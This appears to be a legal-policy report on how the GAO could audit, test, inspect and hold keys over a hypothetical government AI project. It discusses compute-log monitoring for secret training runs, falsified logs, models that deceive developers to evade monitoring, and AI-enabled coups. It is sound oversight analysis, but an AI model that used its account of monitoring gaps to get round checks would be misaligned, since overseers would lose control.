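- The Comptroller General can no longer extend the pause. He has a fixed 100 days to decide a protest, and the law firm Pillsbury's *Articles Posted in U.S. Army* describes the pause as sometimes lasting that long.
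- He can no longer order a department to pay a protester's costs, as the 1984 Act had allowed. Becker left that power undecided because Ameron's case did not involve such an order. The Comptroller General can now only recommend payment.

*Slaughter* has weakened the part of Becker's reasoning that relied on a passage in the now overruled *Humphrey's Executor* distinguishing executive functions from executive power. A judge could say that a compulsory pause imposes an agency of Congress on the President, which Roberts ruled out, or that it merely helps Congress find out what a department is doing while the information is still useful. The second view is closer to how the system works in practice.

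If Congress wants an AI law to include a pause, it could avoid most of this uncertainty by fixing the pause's length in the statute, starting it when the department announces its decision, and letting the department override it by sending Congress written reasons. The GAO would do its work during the pause, but nothing it did or said would change when the pause ended. The Army conceded in *Ameron* that Congress could enact a fixed pause.

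### Fines and seats on boards

Burger's *Bowsher* footnote on the GAO's powers also listed seats on two boards and a power to fine private parties. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 let the GAO check energy companies' records to verify what they had told the government, and let the Comptroller General fine a company that disobeyed his orders.

The best defense of this power is that it supported an inquiry, and the Court accepted in *Buckley* that inquiries need some means of compulsion. But a fine is a punishment, while a subpoena only makes someone hand over information. Here the same official made the demand, decided that the company had disobeyed it, and set the fine. A law that left the penalty to a judge would be much safer.

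One of the seats was on the Chrysler loan board, where the Comptroller General voted with the Secretary of the Treasury and the chairman of the Federal Reserve on up to $1.5 billion of loan guarantees. The other was at the United States Railway Association, which planned the rescue of bankrupt railroads in the Northeast. Chrysler repaid its loans in 1983, and Congress abolished the Railway Association in 1987, so little was left to challenge after *Bowsher*.

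Congress could easily be tempted to give the Comptroller General a similar seat on an AI project's safety board. If the board approves or forbids anything, a voting seat gives the Comptroller General a share in executive decisions. In *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a committee of two legislators and one executive official that voted the Philippine government's shares in companies it owned.

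Making the Comptroller General a nonvoting member of an AI safety board would not solve the constitutional problem. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate used to sit on the Federal Election Commission as nonvoting members. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that this was unconstitutional because their mere presence could influence the commissioners. That court would probably hear any challenge to an AI safety board. A law could let GAO staff attend the board's meetings and read its papers as auditors, without making the Comptroller General a member.

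## Which functions of a state-run AI project a legislative agency could perform

No court has ruled on what a legislative agency may do in an AI project. The answers in this table are inferences from the rulings on budget cuts, elections, airports and bid protests. The test in those cases is whether a task only informs Congress or also binds someone. The table applies that test to the invented project at the Department of Energy, where the Secretary of Energy directs the work, one company trains the model and another tests it.

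| Task | Could the GAO do it? | Condition, or who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the project's money and computing use | Yes | The department decides how to respond |
| Repeat safety tests on the model | Yes | No result may have an automatic legal effect |
| Investigate incidents | Yes | Evidence of crime goes to the Justice Department |
| Assess the technology and its likely effects | Yes | None |
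| Receive disclosures from project staff | Yes | A court or executive agency decides claims of retaliation |
| Publish an opinion on whether the project obeys its statute | Yes | The department may disagree |
| Station inspectors inside the project | Probably | Nobody may need their approval |
| Hold a second key to deployment | Probably not | Congress by joint resolution, or an executive officer |
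| Decide what to declassify | Probably not | An executive officer, after hearing the GAO's advice |
| License laboratories or testing companies | No | An executive officer |
| Impose fines | No | A court |
| Write binding rules for laboratories | No | An executive department, or Congress by statute |
| Order a halt to training | No | An executive officer, or Congress by statute |
| Approve release of the model | No | The Secretary |
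| Allot computing power | No | The Secretary, or Congress by statute |
| Run the model for the project and keep its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | No | The department or its contractor |
| Prosecute | No | The Justice Department |
| Choose the project's managers | No | The President, the Secretary or the contractor |

### Auditing, testing and investigating

The GAO could audit the project's use of computers much as it could audit its spending. A large training run is hard to hide from someone who can read the machines' logs. Suppose the department has 100,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A secret run of that size would keep every chip busy for a million seconds, or about 12 days, or a tenth of the chips for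 almost four months. An auditor who compared the logs with the list of approved runs would have a good chance of finding it, unless someone had falsified the logs.

Secret runs could give a few people sole access to the most capable AI systems, which they could use to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, recommends that developers share information about how they use computing power and that governments require this. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also favors comprehensive logs of the government's own AI use, which would count as federal records. The GAO could check these logs without making decisions that bind anyone.

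Safety testing is also mostly inquiry. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Its staff would run classified tests, attack models as a skilled adversary would, report the results to developers and recommend ways to contain the risks. The GAO could do all of this because the work produces only information or advice.

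The same bill requires developers to hand over code, training data and weights if the Secretary needs them for the program. A developer that refuses may not release its system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. If Congress moved the whole program to the GAO, auditors would decide whether a company had handed over enough to be allowed to release its system. A drafter could instead have the GAO test the model and a judge or executive official decide whether the company has complied.

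GAO staff could also give their own view of the results. They might report that the model gave useful help with a dangerous virus in 12 of 200 attempts and that they consider this too many. How much risk to accept is a policy question, but auditors may give opinions on policy as long as those opinions aren't binding.

Investigating an incident would resemble the fraud inquiries the GAO already conducts. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents is a reasonable starting point. It includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But computer logs may disappear before the auditors arrive. A GAO order to preserve them might count as part of the inquiry, like a subpoena. Congress could avoid that question if the statute required the department and its contractors to keep certain records for a set time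 after any incident.

Project staff may know about problems that no test would reveal. The FRONTIER Act would let employees report incidents confidentially to an official at the Department of Commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the GreaterWrong forum, criticizes the Act for not protecting those employees from losing their jobs. An earlier draft by the same sponsors included that protection. In a state-run project, the Commerce official and the employee's own managers would all answer to the President, so an employee might reasonably prefer to go to the GAO. Its auditors could hear the complaint, investigate it and tell Congress if a manager had punished the employee. They could not order the department to reinstate the employee, because that would settle a legal dispute between two parties.

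The GAO's lawyers could publish an opinion on whether the project obeys its statute, as they do now about withheld money. The danger is that Congress might give the opinion legal effect, for example by protecting a contractor from lawsuits if it followed the GAO's advice. People the contractor injured would then lose the right to sue because of what the GAO wrote. The Election Commission's advisory opinions had a similar flaw.

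### Tasks that would bind the project

The GAO can report a violation, but it cannot impose fines or prosecute, and the Justice Department must bring the case. The other forbidden tasks have permitted versions that can closely resemble them.

The GAO may publish recommended safety practices for AI laboratories, and Congress may enact them by copying the text into a statute or by naming a particular edition. A law that required laboratories to follow the practices "as the Comptroller General revises them" would probably be unconstitutional, because each revision would change the laboratories' legal duties without a vote in Congress.

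The department has a conflict of interest when it chooses the company that tests its own model. The GAO could respond by publishing an assessment of the testing company's independence. Licensing testing companies could also address the conflict, but the GAO would then decide which companies could do business. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to examine the largest AI developers. The Comptroller General would publish an assessment of the whole market each year, covering how many auditors there are, whether they can meet demand, and whether anything threatens their independence from the AI industry.

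Deciding how much computing power each of the project's teams gets is part of managing the project. The auditors would still need computers for their tests, and Congress could reserve a share of the chips for them in the statute, such as 1 percent, which would be 1,000 chips in the hypothetical project. The department would then be obeying a limit that Congress had enacted. If the GAO could demand as much computing power as it liked, it could slow the project down by taking its machines.

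Similarly, an auditor could hold a copy of the model's weights for testing without deciding, as an operator does, who may run the model and for what. The copy would still be a serious security risk, and GAO does not seem ready to guard one. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers the agency's use of AI in its own work, rates the agency's data and infrastructure as "foundational", the lowest of three levels of maturity. Auditors could avoid this problem by testing the model on the department's machines, but they would then depend on the department for access.

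Choosing the project's managers is executive work, and so is vetoing their appointment, a power the airports board had. The GAO could do neither, but it could report, for example, that the project's head of safety had no experience of safety work.

### Two wordings of one clause

Suppose a drafter wants the GAO to respond when a model looks dangerous. One clause might read:

> If the Comptroller General finds that a model presents an unacceptable risk, he may order the project to stop training or using it.

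This would almost certainly fail. The Comptroller General would interpret "unacceptable risk" and apply it to the facts, and the Secretary of Energy and the contractors would have to obey his conclusion. It makes no difference that he "may" give the order and might never do so, since the airports board's unused veto was also unconstitutional. Another version might read:

> The Comptroller General shall test each model before the Secretary first uses it, and shall report the results to the Secretary and to Congress within 30 days after the tests begin.

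This should be constitutional, because the Secretary remains free to use the model whatever the report contains. The law could also let the Comptroller General publicly recommend stopping the project. But barring the Secretary from using the model until the report arrives would bring back the constitutional problem, because the GAO could block the model by never finishing the report. A law with that restriction would have to let the Secretary go ahead on a fixed date, even without the report.

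A fair objection to the permitted clause is that a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm in 30 days. An early warning requirement could partly address this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to act. Congress could give the GAO the same duty and have it warn congressional committees as well.

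Someone in the executive branch would need the power to stop the model. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

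This arrangement would work less well against the government's own project. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Commerce Secretary's power might not reach a model that the Department of Energy was using lawfully. According to Trahan's summary, these orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even if Congress removed the exclusion, one cabinet member would be ordering another to stop a project the President wanted, and the President could dismiss either of them.

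The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has the same weakness. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. The technical requirement would be useful in a state-run project regardless of who could give the order.

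### Inspectors stationed inside the project

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every U.S. commercial nuclear power plant. A law could similarly station GAO staff in the offices and computing centers of a state-run AI project. They would see things that records leave out, such as a team skipping a safety procedure because it was behind schedule. GAO's AI strategy makes a similar point about audits in general, that AI cannot replace "first-hand evidence and direct observation" from site visits.

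Being present, watching, asking questions and reporting are all parts of an inquiry. The department would have to let the inspectors in, but that duty would come from the statute, and *Buckley* allows an inquiry some means of compelling disclosure. The arrangement becomes constitutionally doubtful when the inspectors gain a role in the project's decisions.

An inspector could easily acquire a veto without anyone intending it. Suppose a manager plans to connect the model to the internet, an inspector remarks that he would not do that yet, and the manager drops the plan. The inspector has given no order, and this kind of influence cannot be unconstitutional by itself, since every audit influences people. But if the project's written procedures later require the inspector's initials before any such connection, he has a veto. The department, not Congress, would have created it, but the majority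 in the airports case did not accept that the consent of the governments involved could cure a veto by Congress's agents.

The inspectors should attend meetings as observers, not as board members, even nonvoting ones. The administration might still object to an agent of Congress listening while officials advise the Secretary. Congress could bar the inspectors from those discussions and instead give them access to the decision and the evidence behind it.

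Inspectors who stay too long can become bad auditors, because they may make friends with the staff or end up checking procedures they helped design. The GAO's own auditing standards forbid auditors to take over management's responsibilities in a program they audit. Moving each inspector after about two years would help, but it would add to the cost of continuous coverage, which is already expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed day and night needs at least five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave.

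Software could do some of the monitoring. Forethought proposes automatic systems that would alert an outside body, such as a court or congressional committees, to suspicious behavior by the government's AI. The GAO's inspectors could receive these alerts too. The alerts would only give them information, as long as the system did not also shut the model down on their instructions.

### A second key

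In a two-key system, two people must each act before something can happen, as with the officers who launch nuclear missiles. The department could apply this to an AI project by encrypting the model's weights and splitting the decryption key, so that nobody could run the model without both parts. Giving the GAO one part is attractive because everyone else with a say in the hypothetical project has a reason to want the model in use.

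A power to withhold a key is a power to forbid, regardless of the technical design. A supporter could argue that the GAO would not be ordering anything, since the Secretary would still make the decision and the Comptroller General would only have to agree. The airports case is a strong answer to this, because the review board there could not propose a plan either and could only prevent the authority from carrying one out.

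The GAO might hold a key to the model that it had no discretion to withhold. The law could keep the model locked for 30 days after the Secretary's decision, much like the fixed pause in bid protests. But the auditors could still refuse to use the key when the 30 days ended, leaving the Secretary to sue them. A lock that opened automatically on that date would be safer. It would also stop the department from secretly skipping the delay, which a legal rule alone cannot do. The system could notify the GAO whenever anybody used a key.

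If Congress wants a second key that can really stay unturned, it has at least three lawful ways to get one.

- **Approval by joint resolution.** The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses this device for a smaller matter. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the AI systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A law could treat the first use of a state-run model in the same way. This satisfies *Chadha*.
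- **A key for another executive officer.** The President could dismiss the officer for refusing to turn it. But a dismissal is hard to hide, and the law could require the President to explain it to Congress before a replacement used the key.
- **An expiry date.** Congress could authorize the project for, say, two years at a time. It would then have to pass a new law to keep the project going, and if it did nothing the project's authority would end. Forethought lists such sunset clauses among the features that a government-led AI project should have.

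Approval by joint resolution gives Congress the most control, but members would have to vote on a classified model that few of them understood. Since most measures need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could block approval. To prevent this, the statute could set a short deadline for a vote by simple majority. A President who wanted to use the model in a war might argue that Congress was interfering with his command of the armed forces. Nobody knows how a court would rule, though Congress could reply that it did not have to fund the model in the first place.

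In each of these arrangements, the GAO's tests would give the keyholders evidence independent of the department's own assurances. A senator could use it in deciding how to vote, and an officer in deciding whether to risk his job.

### Deciding what to declassify

If the department could classify every embarrassing test result, the GAO's public reports on the project would contain very little. A legislator might therefore want the Comptroller General to decide which parts of a report the public may read.

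Most classification rests on the President's orders. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court traced his authority over national security information mainly to his constitutional role as commander in chief. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by statute, and the Department of Energy decides when any of that information can safely be released. Both kinds of secrecy might apply to an AI model at that department, especially one used in weapons work.

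Declassification changes what other people may lawfully do. For example, an engineer who would have committed a crime by discussing a test result may discuss it freely once it is declassified. The official who declassifies information applies a legal standard, usually by weighing harm to national security, and the decision binds everyone with access to the information. Under the reasoning in *Bowsher* and the airports case, the Comptroller General probably cannot make that decision.

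A Senate procedure gives some support to the view that GAO could publish classified information. Since 1976, the full Senate has been able to vote to publish classified information that its intelligence committee holds, even if the President objects and without passing a law. But publishing a secret does not declassify it, and everyone else who knows it would still have to keep quiet. The Constitution also protects senators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and GAO staff who published a secret on their own judgment probably would not have the same protection.

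Congress can still make it harder to misuse secrecy. The FRONTIER Act contains a workable model for private audits. It lists the grounds for withholding parts of an audit, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and requires the public version to describe what is missing and why. An official who thinks a developer has withheld too much can ask the Under Secretary of Commerce to read the full text and rule within 30 days.

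For a state-run project, the GAO could make the request, and an executive officer outside the Department of Energy could rule on it. The GAO would send its full report to the committees allowed to see it and publish an unclassified version noting which passages it thought the department had no good reason to withhold. Congressional leaders already appoint four of the nine members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on what to release but cannot release anything itself.

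### Where published proposals put the work

Whether or not by design, the recent bills on advanced AI follow the division that *Bowsher* requires, giving binding powers to executive officers and leaving the GAO to study and report. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, before the FRONTIER Act, would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Department of Commerce's AI testing body, into law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the center's director. The opening contents list of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) shows only one role for the Comptroller General, which is to identify risks and obstacles relating to AI.

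OpenAI also wants a stronger center at the Commerce Department, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which annotates the company's proposal. The newest plan is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but they have not yet published the bill's text. To be constitutional under *Bowsher*, the bill will have to give that power to an executive officer.

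These plans suit private companies better than a state-run project, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows. Its testing program would be in the Department of Energy, which in the invented example also owns the model. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the department could use its own model internally without triggering the ban on deployment. Under the bill, the Secretary would also propose ways of managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". If Congress chose nationalization and assigned it to the same department, that department would both develop and test the government's AI.

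The executive offices may also lack capacity. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the Under Secretary's office would be unprepared and short of resources. The bill may change, but a weak regulator at Commerce would find it even harder to regulate the Department of Energy than a company.

Forethought comes closest to proposing a legislative role in a state-run project. It wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security work. It also wants someone to plan a government-led AI project before a crisis, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan exists. The plan would include mandatory external audits and governance boards with several kinds of members. The GAO is well suited to the audits, but not to a seat on a board that makes binding decisions.

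The GAO's present AI work is much more modest. GAO (2025) counted 94 AI requirements that apply across the federal government and ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on AI use. Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that the leaders of a House committee, including Obernolte, have since asked GAO to review federal and state laws on AI. Lawyers and policy analysts can do this work without testing any model.

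### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created a separate agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 to study new technologies and their likely effects. It stopped funding the agency in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's Republican majority was cutting Congress's own staff. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* calls the OTA the most obvious missing piece among the institutions that support Congress.

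The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* recounts many attempts by members of Congress to revive the office. The House included $6 million for it in a 2020 spending bill, but the Senate removed the money. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, sponsored legislation to revive it in every Congress from the 114th to the 118th, once with 51 cosponsors. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). MeriTalk reported that Senator Tillis, a Republican, and Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, are sponsoring a bill to revive the office.

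A revived OTA would be even further from executive power than the GAO. Six senators and six representatives governed the old office and approved its studies. *Bowsher* would plainly bar it from any binding task, but that would not have affected its usual work, which was to write assessments for Congress and leave the decisions to others. Its board was split equally between the parties, which might make its findings on a disputed AI project more credible than the GAO's if one party distrusted the Comptroller General. But the board could also refuse to start a study that would embarrass both parties.

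The GAO is better suited than an OTA to audit a particular project because it already has investigators, offices for classified work and a legal right to see departments' records. An OTA would be more useful for questions outside the scope of any audit, such as how soon the project's methods might produce a system that its operators could not control. The Ash Center at Harvard compares creating a new OTA with expanding the GAO's existing technology team.

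The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would authorize the GAO's technology office for ten years at a time and let it hire specialists, including AI specialists, outside the usual civil service rules. The office's duties would all be analytic. It would evaluate technology assessments that the President or a department sends to Congress, watch for important trends, and brief members, in secret if necessary. The commission has also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would create a separate science and technology adviser's office in the legislative branch.

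The Tech FUTURES Act would authorize $13.4 million a year. At the GAO's 2026 average of about $270,000 per position, that would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computers. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest rules for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which is about 250 times the Tech FUTURES Act's annual amount in each year. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a GAO team would not need to match that spending. But a technology office with that budget and many other subjects to cover could not by itself test a state-run model before each use.

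## Getting access to the records and models of a classified project

GAO auditors could lawfully test a state-run model and read the project's logs, but the department would have to give them access. Although they have a broad legal right to the government's records, enforcing it is slow, and the first Comptroller General who sued under it lost. In 2025 and 2026, several departments refused requests about matters far less sensitive than an AI model.

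### From a request to a lawsuit

Section 717 of title 31 directs the Comptroller General to evaluate programs that the government carries out "under existing law". He may do this on his own initiative and must do it when either house orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Under section 716, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give him the information he requires about its duties, activities, organization and finances, and he may inspect its records to get it.

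If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can take these steps:

1. He writes to the head of the agency, stating his legal authority and his reason for wanting the record. The agency head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why.
2. If GAO still has not seen the record after those 20 days, he may report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
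3. The President or the budget director then has 20 days to block a lawsuit by sending a certificate to the Comptroller General and Congress.
4. If neither does so, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington, using a lawyer he chooses himself. A judge can punish an official who disobeys an order to produce the record.

The certificate must state that the agency could withhold the record from the public under one of two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which mainly cover internal advice and law enforcement files, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". The President or the budget director must make the decision personally and explain it fully.

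Having to explain a refusal to Congress may deter some budget directors, but probably not the current one, Russ Vought, whose office has refused GAO requests. If the Senate confirmed Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland, as Comptroller General, Vought could block Ueland's lawsuits.

The Comptroller General also cannot sue over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically exempts. The President does not have to explain a designation or meet a deadline for making it, so it is an easier way to stop a suit than the certificate.

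A certificate or a designation only prevents a lawsuit. The department still has a legal duty to hand over the record. Section 716 does not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could demand the same record itself.

Even without a certificate, the Comptroller General must wait at least 40 days after his written demand before he can sue. The model clause for the Department of Energy's hypothetical AI project gives GAO 30 days to test a model and report. If the Secretary of Energy refused the test records on the first day, the report would be due before GAO could sue.

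### Walker v. Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a task force under Vice President Dick Cheney to write a national energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had heard that the task force was meeting privately with political contributors, and they asked GAO to investigate.

David Walker, the Comptroller General, asked who had attended the meetings, whom Cheney and the staff had consulted, how they had chosen those people, and what the work had cost. He also asked for minutes and notes, but dropped that request in July 2001. Cheney's office provided some expense records and the names of six staff members, and refused almost everything else.

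Walker followed every step in section 716, and neither the President nor the budget director issued a certificate. In February 2002 he became the first Comptroller General to sue to get records. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, that December, 19 months after GAO's first request.

Bates ruled that Walker had no standing, meaning he had not suffered the concrete, personal injury that the Constitution requires before a federal court can hear a case. Walker had lost nothing personally, since the claim would pass to his successor if he retired. Any injury to his office was an injury to Congress, because the Supreme Court had described the Comptroller General in *Bowsher* as subservient to Congress. Congress had also shown little interest. No committee had subpoenaed the records, and neither house had voted to support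 the suit.

The Comptroller General lost his power over the budget in *Bowsher* because he worked for Congress. The same fact later kept him out of court, even though he was doing what an agent of Congress is supposed to do.

The ruling has obvious weaknesses. In 1980 Congress had passed a law authorizing this kind of suit, but Bates set it aside as too old and too general to show what the current Congress wanted. GAO (2003) complained that the ruling left private citizens with more power to enforce a right to government information than the Comptroller General had. It also said that the chairs of two full Senate committees had asked for the investigation on their committees' behalf, though Bates had said they had not. But Bates was right that suits like this had almost no history, and no court had ever ordered the executive branch to give a document to Congress or its agents.

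GAO decided not to appeal, because the case could have taken several more years and private groups were already suing for much of the same information. It stressed that the ruling did not change its right to records or the agencies' duty to provide them.

Bates did not rule on two of Cheney's arguments, and both could return in a dispute over an AI project. One was that section 717 did not cover the task force because the President had created it under his constitutional powers and not under a statute. A President who started an AI project by executive order could make the same argument, although the project would still spend money that Congress had appropriated. The safest way for Congress to prevent this argument is to establish the project by law.

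Cheney also argued that only the executive branch may go to court to enforce the law. This argument is weaker because the suits that *Buckley* ruled out were over violations of election law, whereas a suit for records is part of an inquiry.

### What Congress changed in 2017

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the *Government Accountability Office Improvement Act of 2010* (2010), which would have stated clearly that the Comptroller General could sue. Some agencies made auditors read records on the premises without copying them, even when nothing in them was sensitive. The bill would have guaranteed auditors the right to make copies and let GAO put witnesses under oath when investigating fraud or misconduct. An earlier draft also covered interviews with agency employees, but the committee removed that provision.

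The bill did not become law, and the U.S. Congress' *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017) was narrower. It confirmed that the Comptroller General may obtain the records he needs for audits, evaluations and investigations, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also required courts to treat that authorization as in force until Congress repeals it. It did not mention copies, oaths or interviews.

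In the House debate on January 4, 2017, Representative William Lacy Clay, a Missouri Democrat, said the bill would explicitly give GAO standing. The 2017 Act addresses Bates's point that the 1980 authorization was too old to count, but Congress cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of an injury. Bates had relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that members of Congress lacked standing even though a statute expressly allowed them to sue. Another judge might find the 2017 Act sufficient, or might follow Bates.

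A committee of Congress would be a safer plaintiff. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit held that a House committee had standing to enforce its own subpoena to a former White House counsel. An AI law could require the department to answer GAO's requests and let a committee with jurisdiction adopt any unanswered request as its own subpoena. That option would help only when the committee's majority wants the answer.

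### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Several of GAO's recent disputes concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025. Its staff gained access to computer systems at many agencies, and members of Congress asked GAO which systems they could enter and whether they had followed the security rules. Auditors would ask much the same questions about an AI project, where a person with too much access could copy the model's weights.

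For one audit, GAO asked six agencies which of their systems DOGE staff could use. *DOGE* (GAO, 2026), published on September 29 after 18 months of work, reports that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not provide this information. The other four agencies reported more than 23 systems between them but gave too little information for GAO to determine how much access the staff had. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate at all, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

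The Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO many documents but refused to provide screenshots or a routine walk-through that would have confirmed who had access to the department's data. When a GAO lawyer pressed for them, a department lawyer replied within about two hours that its position had not changed and it wanted to close the matter, according to *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. In another audit, GAO could not establish whether DOGE staff had taken required ethics training or filed financial disclosures. MeriTalk reported that the Executive Office of the President and ten agencies had not provided all the records.

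GAO's trouble getting information goes beyond DOGE. In its 2025 investigations into withheld money, only three agencies had given it the information it needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unresponsive in 39 federal watchdog investigations*. In May 2026 GAO's leaders told staff about "significant access issues" and named five agencies as particularly uncooperative: the White House budget office, the Departments of Commerce, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, and the Small Business Administration. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reported that auditors studying the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to work from court filings and press releases.

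Some agencies have refused to provide records because the audit request came from a committee's senior minority member and not its chair. This is a poor legal argument. The Comptroller General might not have to act on such a request, because a single member is not a committee. But section 717 lets him evaluate a program on his own initiative, and his right to records under section 716 does not depend on who suggested the audit.

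Administrations of both parties have delayed giving GAO information. In 2024, GAO complained that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly held up information. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work. Her statement is hard to test because GAO does not count how many audits run into refusals. Congress could require GAO to publish a list of those audits.

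GAO's leaders have advised staff dealing with a stalling agency to consider narrowing their requests, track deadlines, and bring in supervisors or members of Congress. This is sensible for an audit of student loans, where the facts will still be there in a year, but auditors of an AI project might find that the department had already replaced the model they wanted to test.

Two other DOGE audits show how GAO's access affects what it can find. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that the DOGE team at the Treasury had broad access to information in three federal payment systems, and that the bureau running them had not fully applied its own security controls. At the National Labor Relations Board, an employee alleged that DOGE staff had improperly entered case files in March 2025. GAO found no evidence of access, but its review covered only April 16 to July 25 because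 the board's inspector general was already investigating the allegation. GAO's report could therefore be accurate and still have missed the alleged entry in March.

### Intelligence work, secret spending and restricted programs

Most of these disputes involved agencies whose work was unclassified. An AI project could give more reasons for refusing access, especially if intelligence agencies used the model.

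The intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that GAO could not investigate how the President conducted foreign policy, because that was a constitutional duty and not a program under a statute. It added that Congress could get intelligence information only through its intelligence committees. The House voted in 2010 to confirm GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies, but the White House budget director threatened a veto. Congress settled for a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on the subject.

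The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), also called Intelligence Community Directive 114, tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO and forbids them from categorically denying it access. But it generally closes four subjects to GAO audits: intelligence collection, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and intelligence funding. The head of each agency decides what to release. According to the statute as reprinted by FindLaw, the Director of National Intelligence need only consult the Comptroller General before amending the directive.

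Support from an intelligence committee does not necessarily help GAO get access. *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2022) describes a CIA rule for cases in which such a committee asks GAO to obtain information. If the directive bars GAO from the subject, the CIA sends the answer to the committee instead. The committee's small staff then has to do the analysis it wanted GAO to do.

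The directive still lets GAO review some subjects, mostly administrative ones. GAO has since reviewed the intelligence agencies' use of contractors, which senators discussed at a 2014 hearing, according to FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016). McClanahan, who runs a public interest law firm specializing in national security, overstated the limits in concluding that the directive leaves GAO with "basically nothing". But a model that analyzes intercepted messages would be among the subjects closed to GAO.

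The Energy Department has an office that belongs to the intelligence community. The directive also applies to any other part of a department that the Director of National Intelligence and the head of that department jointly designate. The Secretary could therefore bring the whole AI project under the directive if the Director agreed.

Some spending is also beyond ordinary audit. The CIA and the Defense Department can pay for certain confidential work on an official's signed certificate, without the usual receipts. Agencies' duty to give GAO information under section 716 excludes some of this spending, and Directive 114 expressly does not authorize GAO to audit that spending. If one of these agencies paid for part of the AI project this way, the auditors might be unable to determine the project's total cost.

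The military's special access programs restrict information to people whom the program has individually approved, so an ordinary top secret clearance is not enough. Section 716 does not exempt these programs, but an official can keep auditors out by declining to approve them. GAO does get access to some of the most secret programs. It briefs the defense committees orally on classified aircraft, missiles and space systems, and it credits one of these assessments with saving about $4 billion.

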